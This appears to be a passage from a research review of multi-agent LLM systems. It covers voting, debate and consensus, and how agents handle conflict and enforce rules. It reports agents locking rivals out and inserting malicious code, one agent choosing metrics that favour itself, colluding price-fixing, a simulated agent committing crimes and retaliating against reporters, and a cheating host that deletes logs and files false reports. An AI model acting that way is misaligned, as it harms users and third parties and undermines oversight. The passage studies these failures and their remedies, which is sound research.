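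Even separate calls may add little variety when the same model answers them all. If the answers are as closely correlated as a small model's numerical estimates were, a million of them provide hardly more information than 30. Giving agents different characters and histories should lower the correlation, but a million agents running on Llama 3 8B are still far from equivalent to a million independent ones.

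Large runs are also hard to repeat. The million-agent simulation needed 24 high-end GPUs for up to a week. When Yang and colleagues ran one much smaller simulation ten times, with some unrelated posts mixed in, only six runs gave similar results. The result of a single large run could therefore depend on chance as much as the endings in Emergence World did.

### Which failures were new

Most of the misbehaviour seen in large populations had already appeared in small groups. Pairs of agents in CAMEL got stuck in loops, Smallville's 25 inhabitants invented facts, and AgentVerse's maths agents gave in to wrong criticism. The shift towards more extreme advice in OASIS appeared with 196 agents. Herding on false posts is the one behaviour researchers saw at 10,000 agents but not at 100, and the larger amount of data may explain the difference.

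The failures that appeared only in the largest systems mostly involve infrastructure the agents share. In Project Sid, one overloaded server made agents unresponsive. On Moltbook, people registered accounts by the thousand, and one open database exposed every account's tokens. A forum with ten agents could have the same database flaw, but the damage would be much smaller. These failures can happen without any change in how the agents behave, and ordinary engineering, such as access controls and limits on registration, would address much of the problem.

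Moltbook's decline also allows a rough comparison between populations of different sizes. De Marzo and colleagues followed posts from the middle of each month from February to August, while the active population was shrinking. How long posts kept attracting comments followed nearly the same pattern every month, so this behaviour hardly depended on the number of active agents. Researchers could also count spam, false claims and risky instructions per active agent over the same seven months, though they would have to allow for changes in the models and in the site's rules.

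## How do agents settle disagreements about the right answer?

When agents disagree about a fact that no quick test can settle, the group needs a decision rule, a procedure for turning several views into one decision. Researchers have compared these rules mostly on exam-style questions with known answers. A plain vote has proved hard to beat, though adding agents improves its accuracy much less than one would expect from simple arithmetic.

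### Five procedures and one patient

Suppose five agents read the same patient's notes. Two diagnose flu, two pneumonia and one bronchitis.

In a majority vote, each agent names one diagnosis and a program counts the votes. Most systems accept the most common answer even if fewer than half the agents chose it. No single agent can block the decision, but votes can tie, as flu and pneumonia do here. The agents must then talk and vote again, or the program must pick at random.

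In a ranked vote, each agent orders all three diagnoses, and the one with the best average rank wins. Suppose the two agents who favor flu and the two who favor pneumonia all put bronchitis second, and the fifth agent puts bronchitis first and flu second. Bronchitis then wins with an average rank of 1.8, against 2.0 for flu and 2.2 for pneumonia, although only one agent thought it most likely. This result is reasonable if the agents' second choices carry information, but not if they filled them in carelessly. No single agent has a veto, and ties are less common.

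The agents can also discuss the case until all of them agree. One proposes a diagnosis, and the others accept it or suggest changes. Any agent can block the decision by refusing to agree, so designers usually limit the number of rounds or require only a majority.

In a debate, every agent first answers alone. Each then reads the others' answers and reasoning and answers again. After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes a vote, so a stubborn agent can't prolong the debate, though it may sway the others.

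Finally, a judge can read all the answers and either pick one or write a new one that merges them. The decision is final when the judge answers, and only the judge can delay it. A judge that merges answers may produce a diagnosis that none of the five agents proposed.

### What voting adds

The classic argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. As *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (2026) explains, it concerns a majority vote between two options. If every voter is equally likely to be right, with a chance above one half, and their votes are independent, a larger group is more likely to be right, and its chance approaches certainty. With an odd number of voters N, each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

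P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k above N/2

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The last column below shows what happens if half the time all the voters make the same draw and so act as one voter.

| Voters | Each right 70% of the time | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 70%, same draw half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
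| 1 | 70% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 35% | 74% |
| 9 | 90% | 27% | 80% |
| 99 | over 99.9% | 2% | 85% |

If nine independent voters are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 90% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority vote is less accurate than a single voter. Voters who share the same draw give the same answer, so the group does no better than one voter. If this happens in half of all cases, the group's accuracy falls from 90% to 80% (½ × 90% + ½ × 70%), and adding more voters can't raise it above 85%.

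### Why copies of one model gain so little

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) explain in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that separate answers from copies of one model to the same question are independent draws from the same probabilities, not one shared draw. Those probabilities vary from question to question. On some questions the model's most likely answer is wrong, and adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

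For example, suppose a test has two options per question, and a model is right 90% of the time on the easy 60% of questions and 40% of the time on the rest. Its average is 70%. A majority vote among three copies gets 72%, but nine copies get 71% and 99 copies get only 61%, because the large group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the hard ones.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 13 small and mid-sized models in groups of up to 30 agents. On school maths problems, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time. At least one of 30 agents was right on 54.4% of the problems, but a vote among five agents scored only 34.1%. Most of the models had to answer before explaining, which lowers their maths scores, so these figures are weak evidence about agents that reason first.

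Averaging didn't help much with rough numerical estimates either. The share of estimates within a factor of ten of the reference answer rose from 31.6% for one agent to 33.4% for thirty. About 87% of the squared error came from biases that a model repeated every time it answered the same question.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Groups of different models have a similar problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with a predicted 94% if its members' errors had been independent. The best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

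*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was less accurate than the best single model (84.3% against 90.5%), even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average, so a tempting wrong option can win the vote.

Better models won't necessarily solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more alike when the models were more accurate or came from the same developer.

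Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a group that picks one of its members' answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, where β is the share that every member gets wrong. For 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, β was 5.2% on a set of competition maths problems, so even a perfect judge choosing among their answers would have scored only 94.8%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems that every model missed. A judge that writes its own answer can exceed the limit, but only by solving problems that all the models got wrong.

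### Voting compared with consensus

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven decision rules while keeping the rest of the discussion the same. Three agents, all running on Llama 3 8B, each played a different expert. Under the four voting rules, they talked for three rounds and then voted, with another round after a tie. Under the three consensus rules, they talked until more than half, more than two thirds or all of them agreed. A discussion ended after five rounds even without a decision.

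| Test | Average score with voting | Average score with consensus |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| Specialist science (GPQA) | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD 2.0) | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| Multi-step yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | 58.6 | 58.4 |
| Murder mysteries (MuSR) | 54.8 | 28.4 |

On average, consensus scored 2.8 points higher on the first three tests, which mainly need knowledge, and voting scored 13.2 points higher on the other three, which need reasoning. Kaesberg and colleagues therefore recommend consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. The evidence for voting is weaker than it looks from the average, because there was no real difference on StrategyQA and the gap was twice the average on the murder mysteries, where the small model failed to follow the prompt under the consensus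 rules. Llama 3 70B didn't have that problem, and the large gap disappeared. With that model, discussion of any kind beat a single agent reasoning step by step in only a few cases.

On reading comprehension, voting did better than consensus when the text contained the answer and worse when it didn't. This may be because agents under a consensus rule can object to an invented answer, whereas agents who vote have to pick one of the proposals.

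Consensus took only 1.42 rounds on average, so agents rarely used their power to block. The same agreeableness caused deadlock in approval voting, where each agent may vote for as many answers as it likes. Agents often approved every answer, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

### The case for debate

Debate can correct a group whose first majority is wrong, which a vote can't do. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) had groups of three agents debate for three rounds, using 23 small and mid-sized open models. Groups that ran on one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first majorities, and groups that mixed models overturned 63.7%. Agents changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Across four tests of maths and knowledge, debate scored 84.4% and a single agent scored 80.4%.

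However, a debate in which three agents each answer three times produces nine answers, so Ferreira and colleagues compared each debate with a vote among nine separate answers from the same model. The vote scored 84.8%, slightly more than the debate, which used 3.4 times as many tokens. Even without discussion, a vote among nine answers corrects some of the errors of a three-agent majority.

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate among five agents with a vote on their answers from before the debate, which takes even less compute. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compared debate with agents that reconsidered their answers alone, and *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) did the same with other models. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate with voting at six token budgets.

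| Comparison | Debate | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B, two rounds | 73.8% | 76.9% (vote on first answers) |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, two rounds | 69.3% | 72.4% (vote on first answers) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, one model per group | 84.4% | 84.8% (nine votes) |
| Ferreira and colleagues, three models per group | 88.4% | 89.4% (nine votes from the same models) |
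| *Think More or Read More?* | 93.7–94.3% | 93.7–94.1% (vote) |
| *Not All Flips Are Conformity* | 77.35% | 77.35% (private reflection, then a vote) |
| *The Cost of Consensus*, worst case | 20.7% | 48.3% (private self-correction) |

In that worst case, a single agent with one attempt scored 24.7%, so debate made the results worse. But *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave both methods the same maximum budget and found debate slightly ahead on average, with many wins and losses that cancelled out.

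Sajjadi Mohammadabadi looked for the same pattern in nine published studies of multi-agent systems, not all of them about debate. Groups beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their advantage when the single model could also answer several times. On average, groups did 4.2 percentage points worse than baselines that sampled repeatedly or had a similar budget. Most of debate's apparent advantage over one agent therefore seems to come from having more answers to count.

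These experiments mostly used models with fewer than about 30 billion parameters. Ferreira and colleagues chose such models because the best ones already get nearly everything right on these tests, which leaves little for debate to improve. The comparison is still largely unsettled for problems that are hard for the best models.

In Choi and colleagues' tests, the worst method was having a central agent judge and merge the others' answers in each round. Qwen's average after two rounds of this fell to 65.5%, below the 72.1% of a single agent. On simple arithmetic, the central agent scored 43%, while voting scored 99%. These results are evidence against merging answers this way, but they don't rule out using a judge with access to tests or better information.

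### Why talking may not improve the average answer

Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. In their model, an agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers. Suppose an agent gives weight 3 to the right answer and 2 to a wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. It then reads five answers and adds one to the matching weight for each. If the other agents hold the same belief, three of the five will be right on average, which brings the weights to 6 and 4 and leaves the agent's chance of answering correctly at 60%.

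A debate may raise or lower the agents' belief in the right answer, but on average the belief does not change (mathematicians call this a martingale). By contrast, if each agent has a 60% chance of being right, a vote gives the group a higher chance. In the model, agents find right answers no more convincing than wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues changed the procedure to give correct answers more influence, debate improved.

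Sajjadi Mohammadabadi drops that assumption. If a fraction a of the wrong agents become right in each round, and a fraction b of the right ones become wrong, the share p of right agents changes by

(1 − p)a − pb

This is negative when p is above a/(a + b). With a at 30% and b at 10%, the turning point is 75%. A group that starts at 60% rises to 66%, but one that starts at 85% falls to 81%, even though each agent is three times as likely to correct an error as to make one. The second group falls because it has few errors left to correct. The formula ignores conformity because it assumes that a and b don't depend on how many other agents are right.

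### When each agent holds part of the evidence

In most of these tests, every agent reads the same question, so messages can't give an agent new evidence. They can still help it reason better, but so can extra time to think.

Debate should have an advantage over voting when the evidence is split among the agents. For example, three agents might each see a different coin and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. Each agent can only guess on its own, and a vote among their guesses is no better. If they tell one another what they see, all three know the answer.

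Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on similar questions, called hidden profiles, in which the agents have to share and combine facts that each holds separately. Debate beat a vote that had a smaller budget. But even though the group had the necessary facts, debate did worse than random guessing among the four options, and worse than a control in which the messages had unrelated content.

### How correct minorities lose

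*MedAgentAudit* (Gu, Zhu et al., 2025) examined 3,600 medical cases in six frameworks for simulated consultations. A correct minority gave in to a wrong majority in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the framework, and won the others over in only 0.4% to 2.3%.

The first range probably overstates how much correct dissent there was. On the hardest dataset, the MAC framework answered 79% of cases wrongly, and Gu and colleagues counted 80% of its cases as suppressed minorities. The two figures also match closely in four other frameworks. If both are right, some agent had the right answer in nearly every group that answered wrongly, which is hard to believe when the agents mostly shared a model. Human annotators who labelled the causes of failure attributed 5.9% to suppressed minorities and 19.7% to shared gaps in the model's abilities.

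The 24% figure is also too low for its framework, because the average counts a dataset with no recorded cases as zero. Without that dataset, the average would be 29%, and the range across frameworks would be 27% to 38%. The finding that correct minorities rarely prevail is more convincing than any exact rate of suppression.

An agent that changes its answer after reading the others' answers may be conforming, or it might have changed its answer anyway. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* separated these two effects by giving five agents 4,900 questions and following up on the 1,040 on which they disagreed. Individual agents were initially right on 36.9% of these. Accuracy rose to 42.2% when they reconsidered alone, 44.5% when they saw the others' answers and 45.9% when they also saw the reasoning, so more than half of the improvement required no contact with other agents.

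Compared with private reflection, full debate changed 107 majority decisions from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, so it did not improve the group's accuracy overall.

Further evidence suggests that agents conform to the group. *Towards Ethical Multi-Agent Systems of Large Language Models* (Lee, Lauscher and Albrecht, 2025) cites an experiment in which models suppressed their dissent even when they would have decided better alone. Kaesberg and colleagues found that agents were less likely to challenge a group's final answer after reading the discussion behind it. On StrategyQA, reading the discussion cut the rate of challenges by 60%, but this did little damage because most challenges didn't improve the answer.

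### Which remedies work

**Private first answers** are among the best-supported methods. In Kaesberg and colleagues' experiments, agents normally took turns, so the second agent tended to refine the first one's idea. When each agent wrote its own draft before seeing any others, accuracy on StrategyQA rose by an average of 3.3 points. It rose by 7.4 points when agents also saw only the previous round's solutions and had no other communication. Telling agents to be more critical raised accuracy by only 1.1 points, and letting them share reasoning but not final answers lowered it by 6.4 points.

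**Mixed models** have a less consistent record. Chen found that a varied group beats copies of one model when the models are equally good, but that combining models rarely beats using the best one alone. Ferreira and colleagues' mixed groups corrected more errors in debate but still did worse than a vote. A mixture is most useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best, since it usually beats the average member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that five models together made better numerical estimates than any of them alone.

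Giving copies of one model different personalities lowered accuracy in Ferreira and colleagues' tests, and three nearly identical personalities lowered it the most. Having agents role-play experts, as some other experiments did, may therefore also have lowered accuracy.

**Weighting votes by confidence** helps only a little. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes a comparison where weighted votes did slightly better than plain ones if the researchers first corrected for the agents' overconfidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, methods such as weighting models by their accuracy closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. Weighting can't help when every model is confidently wrong on the same question.

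Checking the agents' reasoning is more promising than taking a majority vote, because a correct argument can then win with only one supporter. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that auditing beat both voting and using an LLM as a judge. This approach depends on an auditor that can recognise a correct argument, which is easier in maths than in medicine.

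### What more agents change

Kaesberg and colleagues tested groups of one to ten agents on StrategyQA, with three rounds of discussion and a simple vote. Accuracy rose slightly as the number of agents grew. When they kept three agents and varied the rounds from one to ten, accuracy fell slightly with more rounds, apart from a jump at the tenth. They recommend adding agents rather than rounds, though larger groups also produced more answers and used more computing.

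Agents seem to gain little from reading more of each other's answers. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's maths test, accuracy rose by 26.5 points over two rounds of revision when agents had one partner and by 26.6 points when they had 29. Part of that gain probably came from the chance to think again, since agents had to give their first answers before reasoning.

Adding agents to a majority vote can reduce errors only up to a limit, which depends on how correlated the agents' errors are. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) calculated this limit for agents that are right 80% of the time, using correlations measured between models from different families. Even an infinitely large group would be wrong 4% to 18% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent.

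The number of agents matters most when a rule requires everyone's approval. If each agent independently approves a correct answer 90% of the time, a group of nine approves it unanimously 39% of the time, and a group of 30 only 4%. If the rule instead requires a fixed number of approvals, such as five, larger groups are more likely to accept a bad answer, because a large enough group will nearly always contain five agents willing to approve it. A threshold that suits a group of nine therefore needs adjusting for a group of 100.

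## How are clashes of interest and broken rules dealt with?

Suppose two agents both want the last appointment on Friday. They can negotiate, perhaps by trading Friday for an early slot next week. The group can pass a rule about who goes first, or fine an agent that takes a slot out of turn. The booking program can also refuse the request. Negotiation works only if the agents prefer peace, and a fine works only if the offender minds losing money, but a program's refusal works on any agent.

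*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) points out that older multi-agent systems had machine-readable norms and enforced them, while LLM agents mostly get their norms in plain language and have to correct themselves. In Emergence World, for example, assault was illegal under the rules in the prompt, but the engine still carried out every punch.

### Truces, contracts and mediators

In Anthropic's turf war experiment, three agents had to rewrite the same program in three different languages. Anthropic ran it 120 times per model. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or reached no settlement within four hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked the others out and let them back in. In many truces, the agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

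In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a tournament to find the fastest version. The agent writing in Rust looked for metrics that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped their users' tasks, which ended the conflict but left two of the three instructions unfulfilled.

A bargain can also harm people outside it. When Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product and gave them a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

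*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more formal agreements on six models. In one of its games, the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Without an added mechanism, every model defected.

A contract can make cooperating the better choice. Suppose both agents agree that if only one of them defects, it must give the other 2 points. Defecting then earns 1 point whatever the other agent does, while cooperating earns 2. A mediator can achieve the same without transferring points. It plays for any agent that delegates its move, cooperating if both have delegated and defecting if only one has. An agent whose partner has delegated gets 2 points by delegating too, and at most 1 by choosing its own move.

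Contracts and mediators produced the most cooperation. Playing the same partner repeatedly helped too, but this effect weakened sharply when partners changed.

Contracts worked less well in a busier market. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, set up a market where 18 agents each produced one good and needed two others. A trader could take a partner's goods and deliver nothing. Compared with conversation alone, honest agents earned 29% more with a mediator that guaranteed delivery and 7% less with contracts. They earned less with contracts because many agents rejected or ignored the offers, and trade fell to less than a quarter of its usual volume. Each mechanism was run only once, so the 7% difference could easily be chance.

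### Laws the agents write themselves

Agents can also agree on a rule that binds everyone. Rehm let the five fishers in his version of GovSim write laws as short computer programs. Software tested each law and showed the agents its effects before they voted. A law that won a majority ran automatically in every later round.

When there was enough fish for everyone, 75.0% of runs with laws lasted to the end without starvation, compared with 52.5% of runs without laws. Rehm made six such comparisons, and after correcting for that, this difference could be due to chance. When the lake could no longer feed five agents, laws hardly helped.

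The agents did think of laws that would have helped. One proposal in six would have removed a named member, but only 1.6% of these passed. Rehm put one removal law to the vote in two versions. It won 8% of votes when the preview named an agent that would have to leave at once, and 55% when the removal would take effect only in a later crisis. Agents also favoured themselves. Qwen 3.5 122B approved its own law 85% of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3% of the time when it named Qwen's own agent.

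Voting therefore doesn't remove a clash of interests, because the agents still have the same interests when they vote. Giving the group 100 extra units in a shared treasury at the start worked better. With it, 11 of 40 runs succeeded, compared with one of 40 without it, and ten of those 11 runs kept all five members.

### Blocking the act

Hyland-Wood and colleagues tested what happens when rules are enforced. They rebuilt Emergence World from its published prompts, profiles and logs, because the original engine isn't public. Their town had ten agents and 39 tools, and each run lasted two or three game days. All the agents ran on Grok 4.20, a newer version of the model whose society had died out within four days. The researchers did 79 runs across four studies and registered their hypotheses before each study.

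In most versions, every action was a signed entry in a record. The signature showed which agent acted, and nobody could change the entry later. A rule called a type could check each entry before the engine carried out the action. The strict type blocked the tools for punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

No crimes occurred in the strict runs. Recording actions without a type made no clear difference, as those runs averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in the town without a record. Other types allowed a fixed number of each crime, and no run exceeded its limit. In one of them, the agents reached the limit for intimidation and then started punching, so a rule that covers only the most common offence may just lead agents to commit a different one.

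The design guarantees zero crimes as long as the software works. The agents had no means of attacking the record, so these runs don't show how secure it is. Blocking crimes was also unusually easy, because the four tools had no other purpose. Misuse of a tool for deleting files would be harder to block, since an agent can use it to tidy up its own work or to destroy someone else's.

### Punishing it afterwards

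The second study compared blocking with penalties. A victim or witness could report a crime, and if the report held up, the engine penalised the offender at once. These are the totals for five runs of each version:

| Version | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Upheld reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Penalties, evidence from witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
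| Penalties, evidence from the record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of crimes rose with penalties, though the increase could be chance, because runs of the same version had anywhere from 2 to 123 crimes. Few victims reported crimes, since they had to walk to the police station to do it.

In the third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. With the record, 92% of reports succeeded, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. These percentages are weak evidence of how well agents testify, because the researchers set the odds of success. A witness report succeeded at the rate at which police in New South Wales start legal action over that type of crime, for example 30% for a punch. With the record, every report that matched a real crime succeeded.

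After a penalty, the typical offender committed another crime on its next turn. The median time from a penalty to the same agent's next crime was one game hour, and each agent had one turn per hour. Over the ten runs, offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them.

One agent, Anchor, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. Its profile includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and mentions physical confrontations. In its reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more conflict rather than as a setback.

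By the researchers' rough calculation, agents could also still expect to gain more from intimidation than they lost. Each act gained the offender 80 points of influence, and each upheld report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and certain proof, the expected penalty was about 69 points. For the expected penalty to exceed the gain, victims would have had to report more than 38% of crimes, or 78% if they relied on witnesses.

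### Groups that punish, and a ruler

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose whether to join a group that allowed sanctions. Seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent joined one of two groups and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to the group's pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. In one of the groups, members could spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

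| Players | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

Most models that joined the group with sanctions contributed a lot, but this doesn't prove that sanctions work. GPT-4o's agents essentially never punished anyone, and Llama's gave about 17 rewards for each punishment. Llama's contributions also stayed the same when a punishment took away one token instead of three. Llama may simply be a cooperative model that also tends to join such groups.

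When agents can't avoid costly sanctions, the results are worse. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game and found no gain in cooperation. It traces a drop in cooperation to the cost of the sanction, since changing the word "punishment" to "fee" or "points" made no difference. In Ng and Shen's market, agents could pay 1 point to take 3 from another agent, or pay a fee to complain to a court. The researchers added cheats as the run went on, up to 16 in the last 50 rounds. The table shows points per honest agent:

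| Mechanism | Rounds 1–50, no cheats | Rounds 151–200, 16 cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Automatic regulator with fines | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Conversation only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Court for complaints | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Sanctions that agents pay for | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the last row to each agent leaving others to spend points on punishment. That would make the market perform like one without sanctions, but it did far worse than that even before the first cheat arrived. Perhaps the agents wasted points on punishing each other, or the threat of punishment discouraged them from trading. The regulator, which imposed fines without requiring any agent to spend points on enforcement, did at least as well as conversation alone.

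*Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest fall in crime. It is named after the book in which Thomas Hobbes argued that people submit to a ruler to escape a war of all against all. Nine GPT-3.5 agents could farm, trade or rob one another. A victim could fight back or concede. An agent that conceded became the robber's permanent subordinate, and the robber was supposed to protect it from others. If the robber later submitted to a stronger agent, its subordinates went with it.

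In all four baseline runs, everyone ended up under one ruler, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs, including ones with changed settings, robbery fell from 39% of actions before everyone was under one ruler to 4% afterwards, while farming rose from 48% to 74%.

Some of this follows from the rules. A subordinate could not resist its superior, which by itself reduces fighting. The prompt also told agents to fight back until they had lost many times to the same opponent and then concede, so they were following instructions as well as learning. The result was also fragile, since the agents did nothing but rob and resist when the researchers restricted the model to its most likely words.

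### Why a penalty works on some agents

Memory is one reason Dai and colleagues' agents came to accept a ruler. They remembered their last 30 events, so defeats could add up. With shorter memories they took longer to accept a ruler, and with a memory of a single day they might never do so. Forgetting doesn't explain Anchor's behaviour, though, because Anchor mentioned the reports in its reasoning.

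The payoffs in the prompt also matter. Dai and colleagues told their agents to choose the response with the highest utility and explained how repeated defeats lowered the utility of fighting. Anchor's profile made conflict a goal in itself. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues removed the effects of influence in some runs, crime fell in three of six comparisons and rose in the other three. The influence points therefore don't seem to have driven crime.

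Whether an agent offends depends on both its persona and the model it runs on. In the original mixed world, Anchor had much the same persona but ran on Gemini, and it hardly ever offended. No one has yet tested whether penalties would restrain an offender that runs on a different model.

Penalties may have worked better on agents other than Anchor. In the third study, they committed 28 crimes with witness evidence and 11 with the record. They received only three penalties, so few can have learned from being punished. They may instead have believed the prompt's statement, included when the record was used, that a reported crime "is always proven". Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite another experiment in which agents committed fewer simulated crimes when they expected harsher punishment. Announcing a penalty may therefore matter more than imposing it, at least for agents with no strong reason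 to offend.

### A referee that cheats

All these remedies except private bargains rely on someone to run them honestly. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' fourth study divided the ten agents among three organisations. In one version, Anchor's organisation hosted the town, blocked crimes, kept the only log and judged every report. When it was honest, there were no crimes in five runs.

The researchers then wrote code that made the host cheat by exempting its own agents from the rules, deleting their crimes from the log and filing false reports against the other agents. Anchor committed 71 crimes, more than half of them against its own side. The host rejected all 42 complaints from agents and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, penalizing an innocent agent each time.

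The same cheats achieved nothing in the alternative version, where each organisation checked a copy of the record itself. An action took effect only if every other organisation accepted it, and a report counted only if it was confirmed by every organisation except the accused agent's.

This follows from the design when only one organisation is dishonest. If two of the three conspired, the second rule would apparently let them convict an innocent agent belonging to the third. The first rule also lets any organisation block the others' legitimate actions, and the researchers didn't test a cheat that does this.

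The agents themselves hardly responded to the cheating. Agents in the two honest organisations filed three complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. Nobody proposed expelling an agent of the dishonest organisation, but two days may be too short for that.

All three researchers designed parts of the system they tested, which is a reason for caution, but they published their code and data and reported every run, including those that contradicted their hypotheses. The larger weakness is that every result comes from one model, and most come from one offender whose prompt encouraged it to offend. These studies show that blocking can stop an agent that penalties don't affect, but they don't show how common such agents are.

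### What changes in a larger group

Hyland-Wood and colleagues always used ten agents, and Rehm always used five. Dai and colleagues tried groups of 5, 9 and 15 and found no strong link between size and robbery, but they ran each size only about three times. Ng and Shen's market grew from 18 agents to 34, but all the new agents were cheats. Between the first and last 50 rounds, honest agents' earnings fell by 11% with conversation alone, 15% with paid sanctions and 8% with the court, so punishment was not clearly worse than conversation alone at coping with more cheats.

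Negotiation probably suffers most as a population grows, because the number of pairs that might clash grows much faster than the number of agents. An agent in a large population also meets the same partner less often, and Tewolde and colleagues found that repeated play loses much of its effect when partners change. A mediator avoids the second problem because an agent doesn't need to know its partner.

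**Paid sanctions** become less attractive to the agent paying for them as the group grows. Suppose that in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, spending two tokens on punishment makes a free-rider contribute its full 20 tokens once. The pool then pays out 32 more tokens. In a group of seven, each member gets 4.6 of them, so the punisher gets back more than it spent. In a group of 70, each member gets less than half a token, so an agent does better if someone else does the punishing. A regulator that collects evidence itself avoids this problem, but in a larger group it has more agents to watch and more cases to decide.

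**Blocking** takes more work as the number of actions grows, even if one trusted program does all the checking. It takes more still if every organisation checks everyone else's actions. With 100 actions per organisation per day, three organisations make 600 checks and 30 make 87,000. Requiring everyone's approval also stops more legitimate actions as organisations are added. If each organisation wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate actions, such an action gets through 98% of the time with two others checking, but only 75% of the time with 29. Accepting a two-thirds majority would fix this, but it would also let a large enough group of conspirators approve actions that break the rules.

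### Harm done in speech

A rule on actions can detect that an agent called the theft tool, but not whether a message is a lie, an insult or part of a plot. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge this and didn't measure such harms, so their runs without crime may still have contained threats in ordinary conversation. In Emergence World's second season, agents voted to kill a member because of a false claim, and every step was legal.

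Ng and Shen's most effective cheats mentioned a real trade, which the victim could look up, and added a claim it couldn't check, such as that the partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by 28.5% in the first 50 rounds of this cheating. Over the whole run, honest agents earned 13.3% less than they did with cheats that simply failed to deliver. That figure is uncertain, since an earlier and cruder attack appeared to raise their earnings by 14%. The mediator still let two agents that doubted each other trade safely, but it couldn't get them to make an offer.

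Detecting such messages requires judging what they mean. Another model would probably do this, and it would sometimes be wrong. Suppose each agent sends ten messages a day and the monitoring model wrongly flags 1% of them. With ten agents, it would make one false accusation a day, which a person could look into, but with a thousand agents it would make 100.

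## Who gets to decide, and what happens when authority is unclear?

Passing a rule, judging a report and blocking an action all take authority, and agents don't always agree on who has it. In Anthropic's turf war, all three agents had genuine instructions, but nobody had said whose took priority. A group can avoid this by settling in advance who makes the final decision. The group then depends on that agent's judgement, and an impostor who sounds like whoever is in charge can do more damage.

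### Six ways to allocate authority

Agents can decide as equals, as in AgentVerse's horizontal structure, or one agent can make the final decision, as the solver does in its vertical structure. A fixed orchestrator both makes the final decision and assigns the work. Large groups can put managers between the orchestrator and the workers. A group can instead elect a leader for a limited time, or defer to the member that knows most about the question.

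When permissions are tied to roles, by contrast, an ordinary program keeps a list of what each role, such as tester or treasurer, may do and checks every action against it.

The table counts one link for each pair that has to communicate before the group can decide.

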